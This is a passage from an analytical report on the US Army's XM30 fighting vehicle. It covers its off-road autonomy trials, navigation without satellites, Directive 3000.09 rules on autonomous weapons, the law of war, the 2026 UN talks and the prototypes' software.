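An armoured vehicle also has to stay behind cover, which the shortest or smoothest route may not provide. In the example above, suppose the dry track runs along a crest in full view of the enemy, while the bog lies in a hollow. If the software adds 3 to the cost of every exposed cell, the cost of the detour rises to 32 while the bog's stays at 20, so the planner chooses the bog. To work out which cells are exposed, the software needs a good height map and a guess about where the enemy is. In late 2023 the RACER team began writing planning software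 that includes tactics, and talked with soldiers at a Texas base about how they reason. DARPA has given no measure of how well the software works, so for now the crew would probably have to keep the vehicle behind cover by placing the waypoints carefully.

### Driving without satellites

An enemy can jam satellite navigation by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, or fool the receiver with false signals. Trees and steep valleys can also block the satellite signals. *AlphaTruck* (2026) treats satellite navigation and radio links as unreliable away from roads, so the small off-road test truck it describes runs all its driving software on board.

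Without satellites, the vehicle can still estimate its position by adding up its movements since the last known one. The inertial unit makes a small error in each measurement, and the errors accumulate. If the drift is 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, the vehicle will be 50 metres off after 10 km. This won't make it hit a tree, because its sensors measure the tree's position relative to the vehicle. But its waypoints will be in the wrong place, which could put it on the wrong side of a stream, or well outside the lane, only a few metres wide, that has been cleared through a minefield.

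The vehicle can slow the drift by comparing each lidar scan with the previous one to work out how far it has moved, as Phoenix does. Counting the turns of the tracks also helps, except when they slip. Neither method removes the drift, because every comparison adds a small error. They also work poorly where the ground has few features, such as flat desert or fresh snow. At more than about 10 metres a second, AlphaTruck's movement smeared its sensor data and made its position estimate worse.

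To remove the error, the vehicle needs something with a known location. The software can match the surrounding hills to a stored height map, or a camera view to an aerial photograph. It can also use a satellite signal that comes back for a few seconds, or a radio measurement from another vehicle whose position is known. The simplest correction is for a crew member to recognise a road junction and mark it on the map, although looking for junctions gives the two busy crew members another task. With a good fix every 2 km, the drift in this example would never exceed about 10 metres.

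Another drawback of lidar for a combat vehicle is that it emits light an enemy could detect. Many lidars use near-infrared light, which is invisible to the naked eye but can be visible through night-vision goggles. Others use longer wavelengths that are invisible through ordinary goggles but detectable by some cameras and laser-warning sensors. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Army wants a hybrid-electric drive in the XM30 partly so that it can move and keep watch silently. Using lidar, which fires thousands of laser pulses a second, would undo some of that stealth.

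Unlike lidar, cameras emit no light, and two of them side by side can estimate distance from the difference between their views. They are less precise at long range and work poorly in the dark and in dust. Near the enemy, a crew could switch off the lidar and rely on the cameras or drive by hand, but either choice would give the driver less help when the crew most needs it.

### How well do the test vehicles drive?

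Researchers usually judge self-driving by speed, distance and the number of human interventions, but they don't all count interventions the same way. The 2023 work on uneven terrain counts one when the safety operator has to stop or swerve because of a poor or dangerous decision. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) also counts one when the robot commits to a route that turns out to be a dead end, and includes the time a person spends correcting it. Its five courses add up to only about 1,500 metres of driving.

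For an XM30, how often the driver must intervene matters more than the top speed. At 30 km/h, one intervention per kilometre means one every two minutes, which would leave the driver little time to watch the flanks or answer the radio.

RACER has produced the most impressive public results. In its third experiment, the vehicles made more than 55 driverless runs of about 6 to 18 km each. The fourth, in late 2023, was harder because the two teams had never seen the Texas training areas or any sensor data from them and got no practice runs. The ground had trees, rocks, ditches and creek crossings. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 30 runs of 5 to 16 km with nobody aboard, totaling over 240 km, and equally good results at night.

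Those results came from two-ton wheeled vehicles. DARPA also brought a 12-ton tracked vehicle to Texas. It called the vehicle similar in size to future optionally manned fighting vehicles, though it weighs less than half as much as a Bradley. The vehicle covered more than 48 km in a route-following mode, which is much easier than choosing a way through unknown ground. The purpose was to test its basic controls and collect data.

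| Test | Vehicle | Top speed | Important condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER, third experiment (Army Technology) | Two-ton wheeled | 40 km/h | Nobody aboard |
| RACER, fourth experiment (DARPA) | Two-ton wheeled | 48 km/h | Nobody aboard, unfamiliar ground |
| *AlphaTruck* | One-fifth-scale truck | 36 km/h | All computing on the vehicle |
| *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* | Light off-road vehicle | 18 km/h | Software had the terrain in advance |
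| *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* | Small wheeled robot | 7 km/h | Army's Phoenix software did the short-range driving |

The speeds are the highest each test reached or used, not averages, and none comes from a vehicle as heavy as an XM30. DARPA also left out how often people had to intervene or how many runs failed.

The Army's own assessment a few months later was much less enthusiastic. In June 2024 it tested off-road driving software at Fort Cavazos, Texas (now Fort Hood again). Forterra, Kodiak Robotics and Overland AI were working with the Army on the software. In Defense News' *US Army aims to pick a robotic combat vehicle vendor next spring* (2024), Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, who was in charge of the Army's ground combat vehicles, said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". One robot could not manage the switchbacks on a hill down to a creek.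 The software still had trouble telling a puddle from a cliff, and people had to intervene too often. Dean added that the tests so far had used trails and unimproved roads, so they weren't truly off-road.

This doesn't necessarily contradict RACER's results, even though Overland AI grew out of one of the RACER teams. Dean didn't say whose robot failed, and a vehicle can cross several kilometres of scrub at speed and still get stuck on one steep bend. Stuart Young, RACER's manager, was describing what his research programme had achieved, while Dean had to decide whether the technology was ready to buy, which is the more useful test for the XM30.

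The Army's in-house software had problems too. Its Ground Vehicle Systems Center had spent more than 12 years on the Robotic Technology Kernel, later renamed Army Robotic Common Software. In 2024 the Army used it to drive trucks on highways in Saudi Arabia, at reduced speed and with a safety operator in every driver's seat. According to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024), the trucks stopped or dropped out of robotic mode when their sensors detected speed bumps and bridges, because the software classed these as obstacles. Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the Army was moving away from relying on its own software and negotiating to buy a commercial system.

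RACER's last trials took place in autumn 2025. In October, Army engineers at Fort Hood used the 12-ton tracked vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers at the National Training Center sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes software that can drive without satellites or a prepared map and learn a new environment in a day instead of weeks, which would greatly help an army that doesn't know where it will fight next. A sergeant who used the vehicles called RACER "a great system", which is encouraging, but DARPA's account gives no speeds, position errors or intervention counts. It also has a section urging private investors to buy into the technology.

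Several newer trials could supply the missing numbers. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports that Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI shared about $15.5 million to fit their software to light infantry vehicles, which soldiers were to evaluate in May 2026. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that a joint demonstration of ground robots was due in North Dakota in mid-October. The Army does not appear to have published intervention rates from either trial.

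In August 2026 the Army also chose six companies to build self-driving resupply vehicles for the infantry, which a unit will assess in early 2027. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) lists American Rheinmetall as one of them. The company may learn something from this work that it can use in its XM30, but a supply carrier has a simpler job than the XM30.

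### What the Robotic Combat Vehicle showed

The Robotic Combat Vehicle was an uncrewed scout and escort that soldiers would control from a crewed vehicle nearby. The Army planned light, medium and heavy versions in 2019 but settled on a single size in 2023. It halted the programme in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) quotes the Army as saying it did not want to depend on one company and "pay almost $3 million per copy".

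The robots did have some success. Dean told reporters in 2023 that they had led flank attacks behind smoke and that two of them had held off an infantry company in an exercise, European Security & Defence reported. The Army also found them useful for watching one place for a long time, perhaps partly because that job requires little driving.

The main weakness was the radio link. Because the robots could not drive themselves well, soldiers had to steer them remotely much of the time. In Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024), Army sources said the control vehicle had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of the robots in open country, and trees or buildings could cut this to 500 metres. That puts the soldiers within range of the weapons the robots are supposed to face in their place. Jamming can also break the link.

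A satellite link would reach farther but add delay. Dean worried about delays of more than 250 milliseconds. At 32 km/h, a vehicle travels about 2.2 metres in that time, so the operator steers by an old picture and tends to overcorrect. Remote drivers also lose the feel of the vehicle. Soldiers in the 2020 experiment couldn't sense soft sand or a dangerous slope through a screen, and the robots had no microphones.

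The robots also needed more people because they drove themselves poorly. In early 2024 one control vehicle with five soldiers handled two robots. That July the Army expected two control vehicles to handle four robots, but the platoon needed a third, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024). If each vehicle carried five soldiers, 15 people were operating four robots. Coffman had said in 2020 that the Army wanted one person to control 12 robots by 2035.

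In 2022 Norman called the first AI features for the XM30 feasible, but in July 2024 he was far more cautious about the robots, saying the first ones were "not going to be as autonomous or as capable as we want". The two statements are consistent, because automated steering is easier with a driver in the hull. They suggest that his confidence in 2022 applied to driver assistance, not to a vehicle that could operate on its own.

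Coffman said in 2020 that the robots' target-recognition software worked well in the experiments when they stood still, but that the sights bounced too much for a clear picture when they moved. A planner weighted against rough ground could therefore help the gunner as well as the driver, though the vehicle would lose some speed.

### Easing the driver's work

People discussing the XM30's navigation often confuse three aims: helping its driver, driving it with nobody aboard, and controlling other robots from it. The same software could serve all three, but a failure is much more serious in some cases than in others.

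With a driver aboard, the software can be useful long before it is reliable. It can drive the easy stretches and return control to the driver for switchbacks. It might drive for long periods in a column on a track, with friendly vehicles ahead. The driver still has to notice mistakes in time, but a failure usually causes a pause rather than the loss of the vehicle.

The Army has made its clearest commitment to this aim, in Norman's speech and Heaton's list. Neither man defined how far the XM30 must go without help, or over what kind of ground. Software that can follow a dirt road between two points would fit Heaton's words, and the 2024 tests suggest that companies were then closer to delivering this than true cross-country driving.

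### Driving the XM30 with nobody aboard

With nobody aboard, the vehicle needs either a dependable radio link or software that rarely needs human help. The Robotic Combat Vehicle had neither. If the XM30's radio were no better, a crew driving it remotely through a wood from outside might have to stay within 500 metres of it. If the link failed and the vehicle stopped at a ditch, someone would have to walk over and get it moving again, possibly under fire.

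The XM30 would also be expensive to lose. The Army balked at paying $3 million for a robot it had once described as expendable. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* puts the price limit for that robot's successor at $650,000. An XM30 will cost far more, so sending one ahead without a crew makes sense only when the danger to the crew is very great.

The Army's commitment to autonomous driving is weak, and it has not said publicly how well the XM30 must work without a crew. In an early interview for Shephard Media's *Jury still out on role of optionally manned Bradley replacement*, Col. Andy Boston, a deputy director of the team Norman later led, said the Army was still running simulations and modelling and had not decided which missions the vehicle would perform without a crew. The Army does not appear to have published a list since.

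### Controlling other robots from it

The third aim is to keep the crew aboard the XM30 and have them control robots from it. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) quotes Gen. James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, on the reason for using robots: "We should never again trade blood for first contact." A robot that drives into an ambush warns the soldiers behind it, even if it is destroyed.

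Defence Blog described an early plan for soldiers to operate Robotic Combat Vehicles through a protected radio link with the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle. By October 2024, however, the Army had chosen the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle as the control vehicle, partly because it could keep up with an armoured brigade. Soldiers had also found that the enemy could easily pick out a control vehicle unlike any other in the unit.

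Space is an obstacle to using the XM30 instead. At the Fort Carson ratio, the operators for a pair of robots would take four of the six infantry seats. Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, who ran the Army's rapid technology office, told Breaking Defense in 2025 that he wanted one operator for four robots. That would take only one seat, but the robots would have to mostly drive themselves. He planned to give soldiers two platoons of robots with commercial software for a National Training Center exercise between October and December 2026.

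The Army is committed to ground robots in general. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a February briefing, lists autonomy for combat brigades, including armoured ones, as the top priority of a new programme office and calls for common controls that work across different vehicles. It does not name the XM30 as one of those vehicles. It assigns a team for robotic reconnaissance and minefield breaching to the 1st Cavalry Division, which is also due to try the XM30 prototypes, so the division's soldiers may be the first to find out whether the robots and the XM30 can work together.

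## Who decides to fire, and under what rules?

The Army has described the XM30's software as an aid to a crew that still decides when to fire. Pentagon policy does not require the Army to leave that decision to the crew. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, although senior officials must approve many of them first.

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version is dated 25 January 2023 (Department of Defense, 2023). It covers armed vehicles, whether crewed or remotely operated, but not unarmed ones. It would therefore apply to an XM30 but not to an unarmed supply carrier with the same driving software.

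### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and guide a missile to the target.

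A weapon can be autonomous even if a person is watching it and can stop it, in which case the directive classes it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Neither definition mentions AI, so a gun set off by a crude heat sensor would be autonomous, but a gun with an advanced neural network that only drew boxes on a screen would not be.

With either kind of weapon, the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. On a natural reading, a commander could apply that judgment earlier, by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

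### Testing and approval

Most of the testing duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons too, so the Army must meet them even if a person decides when the XM30 fires. The Army has to test the vehicle in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The controls must make clear which actions the crew has to take and which the software will take, and the crew must be able to switch functions on and off. The Army must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment over the use of force.

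The directive defines failure broadly, to include decoys, jamming, human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". If a gunner fires at a shed because the software marked it as a tank, the Army would have to examine the screen and the training as well as the gunner.

Changes to the system after its first operational tests need further testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. The tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. These requirements conflict, because even an urgent update would have to wait for at least some of the tests.

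Autonomous weapons usually need a senior review as well. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's head of research must also approve them at the first stage, and its head of acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

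A weapon that is only semi-autonomous needs no such review, but one that later gains an autonomous mode generally does. The Army designed the XM30's open architecture to accept new software. An update that let the vehicle choose and attack enemy vehicles by itself would need the approval of those officials, even if the gun and sights stayed the same.

### Is the 2023 version still in force?

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. The revision kept the phrase about human judgment, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, said has been central to the US position at the United Nations.

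A larger change to the directive may be coming. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but it appears that no updated version had been published by early December, so the January 2023 text is the best guide to the rule now in force.

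The new version could be looser. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier order to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its previous restraints. In February and March 2026, the department also took action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

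The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives without a vote, but Congress may limit how far it can go. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law. That would make the standard harder to drop but no clearer, because the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observed. A separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June, is also before the Senate.

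### Applying the rule to the XM30

If the software marks a possible target and a soldier decides whether to fire, the XM30 is a semi-autonomous weapon. The definition of that term allows software to show potential targets to an operator, "provided that operator control is retained" over which ones to attack. Automatic aiming doesn't change the category, because it starts after a person has chosen the target.

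The XM30 is still semi-autonomous if its software ranks the targets and a person approves each one. The ranking may sway a hurried gunner, but it counts as help with the engagement under the directive because the software can't attack anything the gunner hasn't approved.

Software that fires at incoming missiles or drones without waiting for a person is an autonomous weapon. It can be exempt from the senior review, because the directive makes an exception for systems that defend a crewed vehicle. To qualify, the system must have an operator who can stop it, aim at equipment and not at people, and be intercepting an attack that is very fast or too large to handle one shot at a time.

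The exception exists because nobody has time to approve each shot. A rocket fired from 200 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in one second. In the headset research that Warden and colleagues described, people took an estimated 4.6 seconds just to confirm a target and respond. The crew can still choose when to switch the defence on, and can switch it off after a mistake.

A drone detected 1 km away and approaching at 30 metres a second arrives in about 33 seconds, which is long enough for a person to approve a shot. If ten arrive together, the crew has little more than three seconds for each. The exception clearly fits a group of ten. It fits a single drone less well, and it hardly fits a scout drone that is only watching the vehicle.

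A separate exception covers remotely operated vehicles, so the XM30's missile defence could still avoid the review when its crew is outside the vehicle. This exception is broader because it doesn't mention fast or large attacks, but it also requires an operator who can stop the system and allows the system to attack only equipment.

Fairly small changes to the controls can move the vehicle from one category to another, as these invented examples show.

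| What the crew does | What the software does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects one column of tanks | Fires at each tank in the column | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects a model of tank | Fires at any tank of that model it finds | Autonomous | Yes |
| Has five seconds to cancel | Fires at a marked vehicle if nobody cancels | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Switches on the missile defence | Also fires at the soldiers launching the missiles | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |

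The difference between the top two rows comes from the directive's definition of a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a general class or model of tank does not. The crew can see what is in a column it selects, but not every tank of that model that the software may later find, or what is near each one.

Some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security, an online law journal. If the Army gave the XM30 software that could fire by itself and told crews not to use it that way, the restriction would be easy to lift in wartime. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only weapons that the Army does not intend to act autonomously in any mode, and commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exemptions.

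Sharing targets between vehicles makes it harder to tell who has judged what. The Army wants the XM30 to pass target data to other units. One vehicle's software could label an object as a tank and send the label to a crew several kilometres away, whose gunner could fire without a clear view of the object. The weapon would count as semi-autonomous because a person had approved the shot, but perhaps nobody would have checked the label against the image. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would require new definitions. Target sharing seems a good reason to revise the definitions, because the present categories work best when the same crew sees the target and fires.

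Waypoint navigation raises fewer problems under the directive. Steering between map points doesn't involve selecting a target, so a self-driving XM30 with a soldier controlling the gun would still be semi-autonomous.

### The 2019 dispute over ATLAS

The Army has already faced a public argument over its targeting software. In early 2019 it invited companies to an industry day on ATLAS, the targeting prototype it later demonstrated in Maryland. In the notice, it asked for technology that would let ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. That February the news site Quartz ran a story with a headline about turning tanks into AI-powered killing machines, and other outlets also covered it.

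The Army responded by adding a statement to the notice that autonomous and semi-autonomous functions remained subject to Directive 3000.09 and that the notice did not change Pentagon policy. It also promised to check the programme's use of AI against the Pentagon's legal and ethical standards.

Reporters had some reason to be alarmed. "Engage" normally includes firing, and a vehicle that acquired, identified and engaged targets by itself would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The notice did not specify whether a person would choose the target. At the 2020 demonstration an operator chose the target, so the system the Army showed was semi-autonomous.

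The added passage was more a reminder of existing policy than a concession. The version then in force, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in 2017, already applied to ATLAS and contained the standard of appropriate human judgment. It also allowed autonomous weapons, so citing it was not a promise that a soldier would always decide. Stating plainly that the operator selects every target would have answered the critics better.

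### What the law of war requires

The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war. The best-known statement of these duties is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts that its forces are bound by the basic duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them.

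Distinction means that soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objects but not civilians or civilian objects. Recognition software helps with only part of this, as the pick-up truck at the ATLAS demonstration showed. A target's status can also change while its shape stays the same. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target, but a network trained to detect "person" or "soldier" may still draw the same box around them. Under the protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a crew that can't tell should not fire on someone because the software gives a high score.

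The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. To judge this, the crew must know what is around the target and how much destroying it matters. A camera can't show a family behind a wall, and the value of destroying one truck depends on the wider battle. Software that recommends ammunition also affects the expected harm. ATLAS proposed using airburst shells against infantry, which might be sensible in an open field but unlawful next to a crowded house. The XM30's crew would need to be able to change such a recommendation quickly.

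An attacker must take precautions before and during an attack, which means doing what is feasible to verify the target, choosing means that reduce harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Good software could make the duty to take precautions more demanding, because a crew with a sharp thermal sight and a few spare seconds can feasibly check more than a crew without them. If the tracker has mixed up two vehicles, a last look through the gunsight before firing may be the crew's only chance to notice.

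The same duties apply to missile defence, even though it fires at objects, not people. An interceptor or its fragments may hit people near the vehicle, including the XM30's own infantry after they get out. The crew therefore has to consider who is nearby when they switch the system on, because they won't have time later.

The protocol also requires its parties to review new weapons for legality. The directive similarly requires the US military to have lawyers review any purchase or modification of autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons for consistency with domestic and international law. The directive doesn't define "modification", so it is unclear whether the Army must repeat the legal review each time it retrains a recognition model. A retrained model may have the same purpose but make different mistakes. If it confuses more tractors with armoured vehicles, for example, the original review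 is out of date.

Some lawyers consider these duties inadequate for autonomous weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that international law governs human decisions and therefore fails to cover what such weapons do. The article describes ten autonomous drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier, killing at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the target area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

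An XM30 with a soldier choosing each target would leave a much smaller gap in accountability than one that chose its own targets, because a court could judge the soldier's decision. Some gap would remain because the software could mislabel a civilian as an enemy. A gunner who reasonably relies on that label has not meant to attack a civilian and may have committed no crime, and the programmers did not choose the target. The United States could still be responsible as a state, but it may be hard to hold any one person to account, and harder still if the vehicle keeps no record of what the software showed.

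### Is approval within seconds real judgment?

The case for the Army's approach is that searching and aiming take time and attention that soldiers could spend on judgment. If software finds the vehicle and points the gun at it, the gunner can look for a white flag, a friendly marking or a child. Tired soldiers doing this work by hand also make mistakes. Gunners under fire are rarely calm and perfectly informed, so it would be unfair to compare software with one who is.

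The Army also claims that the software makes crews faster, but a crew can't use the same saved seconds both to decide more carefully and to attack more targets. Suppose a crew working by hand spends 10 seconds finding a target, 10 deciding whether to attack it and 10 aiming. If perfect software took over the searching and aiming, the crew could spend all 30 seconds on the decision, or it could keep its decision time at 10 seconds and attack three targets in the time it used to need for one. The Army's ATLAS video advertised the second gain.

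When a crew faces a single enemy tank, the enemy determines how soon the crew must fire, so getting the target sooner gives the crew more time to think. When several targets are in view, or a commander is pressing for speed, the crew is more likely to use the extra time to fire. The Army's argument is therefore strongest when there is a single threat and weakest when there are many targets on the screen.

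Critics doubt that a person's quick approval means much. Human Rights Watch (2023) valued the directive's reference to human judgment, but objected that neither the old nor the new version makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. Under such a standard, the Pentagon could approve a design that gives the gunner one second to approve a shot by pressing a button.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a stricter test. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Six days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council, and the ICRC (2026) published her statement under a title saying that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

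Several governments use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, though Australia was not among them. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one policy document and "meaningful human control" in another. NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in its principles.

Supporters of the American wording can reply that the right amount of control varies. Nobody can approve each interception of a rocket, but a soldier can and should approve a shot at a parked truck, so no fixed rule would suit both. They can also point out that "meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate". That is true of the words alone, but "meaningful" at least makes it harder to count reflexively pressing a button as control, while "appropriate" could allow for very little judgment.

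The experiments described earlier support both sides. People often accepted a wrong cue when it pointed them straight to an object, but West Point cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice. Requiring a person's approval can therefore catch errors, but whether it does depends on the display, the training and the time available.

The Army could test whether XM30 crews exercise judgment by recording how long they look at each alert and how many they reject. In the invented town from the accuracy example, only 9 of 109 alerts were right, so a crew exercising judgment would reject about 11 of every 12. A crew that approved most of them would not be exercising judgment, even though a person had authorised every shot. The directive requires realistic testing and proper training but sets no minimum review time or rejection rate. Adding such a measure would do more to settle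 the argument than replacing one adjective with another.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties held a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Conference president Julien Thoni announced that they had agreed to spend the next two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

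The result fell short of what most states wanted. A clear majority had backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. At around 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been deleted.

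Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States in the title. According to the account of the final night, Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week. The New Indian Express also reports that both countries are reluctant to accept binding limits. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate still commits states to two more years of work, but the United States can veto any binding rule that results.

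States have not settled the definition that would determine whether such a rule covers the XM30. Thoni said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. A definition close to the American one would exclude an XM30 whose crew selects every target, but it might include the vehicle's missile defence unless states exempt weapons that fire only at objects.

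Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and restrict all others. The proposal would ban an XM30 that chose enemy soldiers to attack, but it would probably still allow an automatic defence against missiles, with limits on where and how crews used it.

Some campaigners are also worried about software that only advises. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, included "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies already on the battlefield. A rule covering all such AI could apply to the XM30's recognition software even if a soldier approves each shot. It might, for example, require that the soldier have enough time and information to make a real decision. The November mandate allows for such a rule but doesn't guarantee one.

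## What do the two prototypes carry, and how will the Army choose?

The two XM30 prototypes are General Dynamics Land Systems' Wolf and American Rheinmetall's Lynx. They have a lot in common because both companies worked to the same Army requirements. According to Breaking Defense's *Army’s Iron Horse brigade prepares to test M1E3, XM30 prototypes* (2026), both have a 50mm cannon, an unmanned turret, a hybrid-electric powertrain, an open architecture and extra computing power. Both can also carry missiles and loitering munitions, small drones that fly around until they find a target and then dive into it.

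The Lynx belongs to a family of vehicles that Hungary already uses. *U.S. Army shows XM30 infantry fighting vehicle designs* (Chomsky, 2026) calls the Wolf a new design, but *Competing Bradley Fighting Vehicle Replacement Prototypes Delivered To The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) traces it to the company's Griffin III and, before that, to a vehicle in Spanish service. This history is some evidence that the hulls and tracks will work, but little evidence that the AI will, because the Hungarian and Spanish vehicles have crews of three.

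### The Lynx's software

Far more is public about the Lynx's software than about the Wolf's, though nearly all of it comes from the companies selling the software. American Rheinmetall leads Team Lynx, whose other members are Anduril, Raytheon, L3Harris, Textron Systems and Allison Transmission.

Raytheon makes the boldest claim about AI. In *Revolutionizing a fighting vehicle*, it promises a "third virtual crew member" that will scan an area, identify potential threats and notify the two human crew members. Coffman used almost the same phrase in 2020 to describe what the Army wanted. Raytheon gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or range, so the claim shows the company's goal but doesn't establish what the software can do.

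Anduril, a defence technology company founded in 2017, supplies software called Lattice. In a brochure, Team Lynx (2022) claimed that Lattice would help crews with "the detection, targeting and engagement of threats". Team Lynx now describes Lattice more narrowly, as the basis for a display called the Common Tactical Picture, with automated reporting and shared targeting information. The change may only reflect different marketing, but it leaves unclear whether Anduril's software or Raytheon's would detect an enemy tank and mark it on the screen.

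The Common Tactical Picture combines data from sensors on the vehicle and elsewhere. Aaron Davies, Anduril's lead software engineer for the XM30, told Team Lynx that crews would no longer have to match a radar point to a camera image themselves. To do this, the software has to estimate the position of each object the sensors detect and combine the reports that probably describe the same object.

Sensor fusion can combine reports that belong to different objects. If a radar's bearing is off by one degree, its estimate for an object 2 km away is off by about 35 metres. The software could then match the radar reports for two trucks parked 20 metres apart to the wrong trucks. Data from other vehicles also goes out of date. A truck driving at 10 metres a second will be 300 metres from its reported position after 30 seconds, so the display needs to show how old each report is.

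Davies also said that the software labels objects so that crews "know exactly what they're looking at" and can tell harmless ones from threats, though no recognition software can guarantee that. The display uses NATO's standard map symbols, whose shapes and colours show whether something is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Soldiers already know these symbols, which should shorten their training. But a camera image often can't show whose side a vehicle is on, and crews who see a clear red symbol could mistake a guess for a fact. That risk depends largely on how readily the software uses the symbol for "unknown", which Anduril has not explained.

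The crew controls the display by touch. Anduril gave it large buttons and few menus, an idea borrowed from car screens, because a finger is less precise than a mouse. The screen also shows fuel, ammunition and which way the vehicle is facing. This could save a two-person crew some work even if the target recognition is poor. Davies said crews could act "in seconds instead of minutes", but Team Lynx reports no test with soldiers to support that claim.

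L3Harris supplies the Lynx's sights and the processors that run what its page *Lynx XM30* calls "mission aids and advanced autonomy". The company doesn't explain what the autonomy does. Its older page, *XM30*, describes "third-generation sights" that identify threats from farther away. These may use the Army's new two-band thermal sensor, 3GEN FLIR, but the phrase could equally refer to the third generation of L3Harris' own products.

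### The Wolf's software

General Dynamics has named its software partners but said little about their work on the Wolf. General Dynamics Land Systems' XM30 page lists Applied Intuition, which makes self-driving software for commercial vehicles, and Parry Labs, which makes open software and the hardware to run it. It also lists the engineering firm STC and two other General Dynamics businesses that work on AI and cybersecurity. Applied Intuition is the obvious candidate to supply waypoint navigation, but General Dynamics has not confirmed this.

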